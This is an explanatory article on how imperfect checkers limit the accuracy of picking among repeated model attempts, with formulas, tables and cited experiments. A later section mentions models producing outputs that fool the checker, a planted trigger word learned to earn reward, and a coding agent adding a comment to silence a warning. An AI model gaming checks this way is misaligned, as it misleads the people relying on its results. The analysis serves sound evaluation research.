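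Let p be the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right. The checker accepts a share a of the wrong attempts and rejects a share b of the right ones. Of all attempts, p(1 − b) are right and accepted, while (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. On a harder question with p = 0.05, the same checker gives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%.

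The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the overall chance of delivering a right answer is the figure above multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt is accepted. For the two example questions, this gives:

| Attempts | p = 0.2: at least one is right | p = 0.2: right answer delivered | p = 0.05: at least one is right | p = 0.05: right answer delivered |
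|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 19% | 16% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 56% | 32% |
| 64 | >99.9% | 71% | 96% | 34% |

A better checker raises the limit. Halving a to 0.05 increases it from 71% to 83% on the first question. Wrongful rejections lower the limit, which falls to 56% with b = 0.5 and without halving a. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the limit is 100%, and wrongful rejections only make the search longer.

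This also explains why choosing any SQL query that runs helps so little. Of the 1,534 first drafts by Beskorovainyi's largest Qwen model, 1,418 ran and about 842 were right. A draft that ran was therefore right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for all drafts.

The formula assumes that attempts at a question are independent and that p, a and b stay the same from one attempt to the next. Feedback from earlier attempts breaks these assumptions. Averages over many questions can also mislead, because questions differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right answer in 27% of its attempts at 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would find a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

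Results on a set of questions can get worse as the number of attempts grows. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that with more attempts, wrong programs made up a larger share of those that passed the tests. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later came mostly from hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

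Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. A right program earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong program that passed lost up to 8 points. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. At that penalty, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In the first example above, accepted answers are right 71% of the time, so the system would score higher on average by giving no answer.

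Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the tests, but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. These results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the passing programs were wrong, while Iyengar measured how many of the wrong programs passed. For example, if GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, Iyengar's rates would mean that about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs were wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

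When a model makes only one attempt, a filter can reduce the number of right answers but never increase it. Iyengar examined a coding agent and a language model that accepted or rejected its patches. With one patch per task, filtering lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the filter had rejected about 23% of the correct patches. The best policy was to use no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more. Filtering a single patch can still make sense if a wrong patch does more harm than a missing one.

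### How the risks differ from training

Selecting outputs with a checker can favour those that fool it, just as training can. But selection doesn't change the model, so the share of wrong outputs that fool the checker doesn't grow over time. In the arithmetic experiments with a planted trigger, training taught the model to write "python" to earn the reward. Selection could accept an answer containing that word, but wouldn't make the model write it more often. Fixing the checker solves the problem for selection, but a model already trained with the faulty checker may keep producing such outputs.

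Gupta and Joshi conclude that random checker errors mostly slow learning in training, where they partly cancel out over many updates. When a checker is used to select an answer, a single wrong acceptance can reach the user. Running the check again helps with chance errors but not with a fault that recurs, and several checkers may share the same fault. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

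Choosing the highest-scoring answer is also risky because an answer can score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. In Iyengar's tests of one learned scoring system, the top-scoring answers were right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA's science questions. On GPQA, answers accepted by a single judge were right more often (46–49%).

Repair loops are closer to training because the model can respond to the checker within one conversation. A coding agent that keeps receiving the same warning might add a comment to suppress it, even though the agent's weights have not changed.

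Developers often train the next model to imitate answers that a checker accepted. Stroebl and colleagues warn that if the checker is faulty, the training data will include wrong answers, which the next model may learn to produce even when no checker is used.
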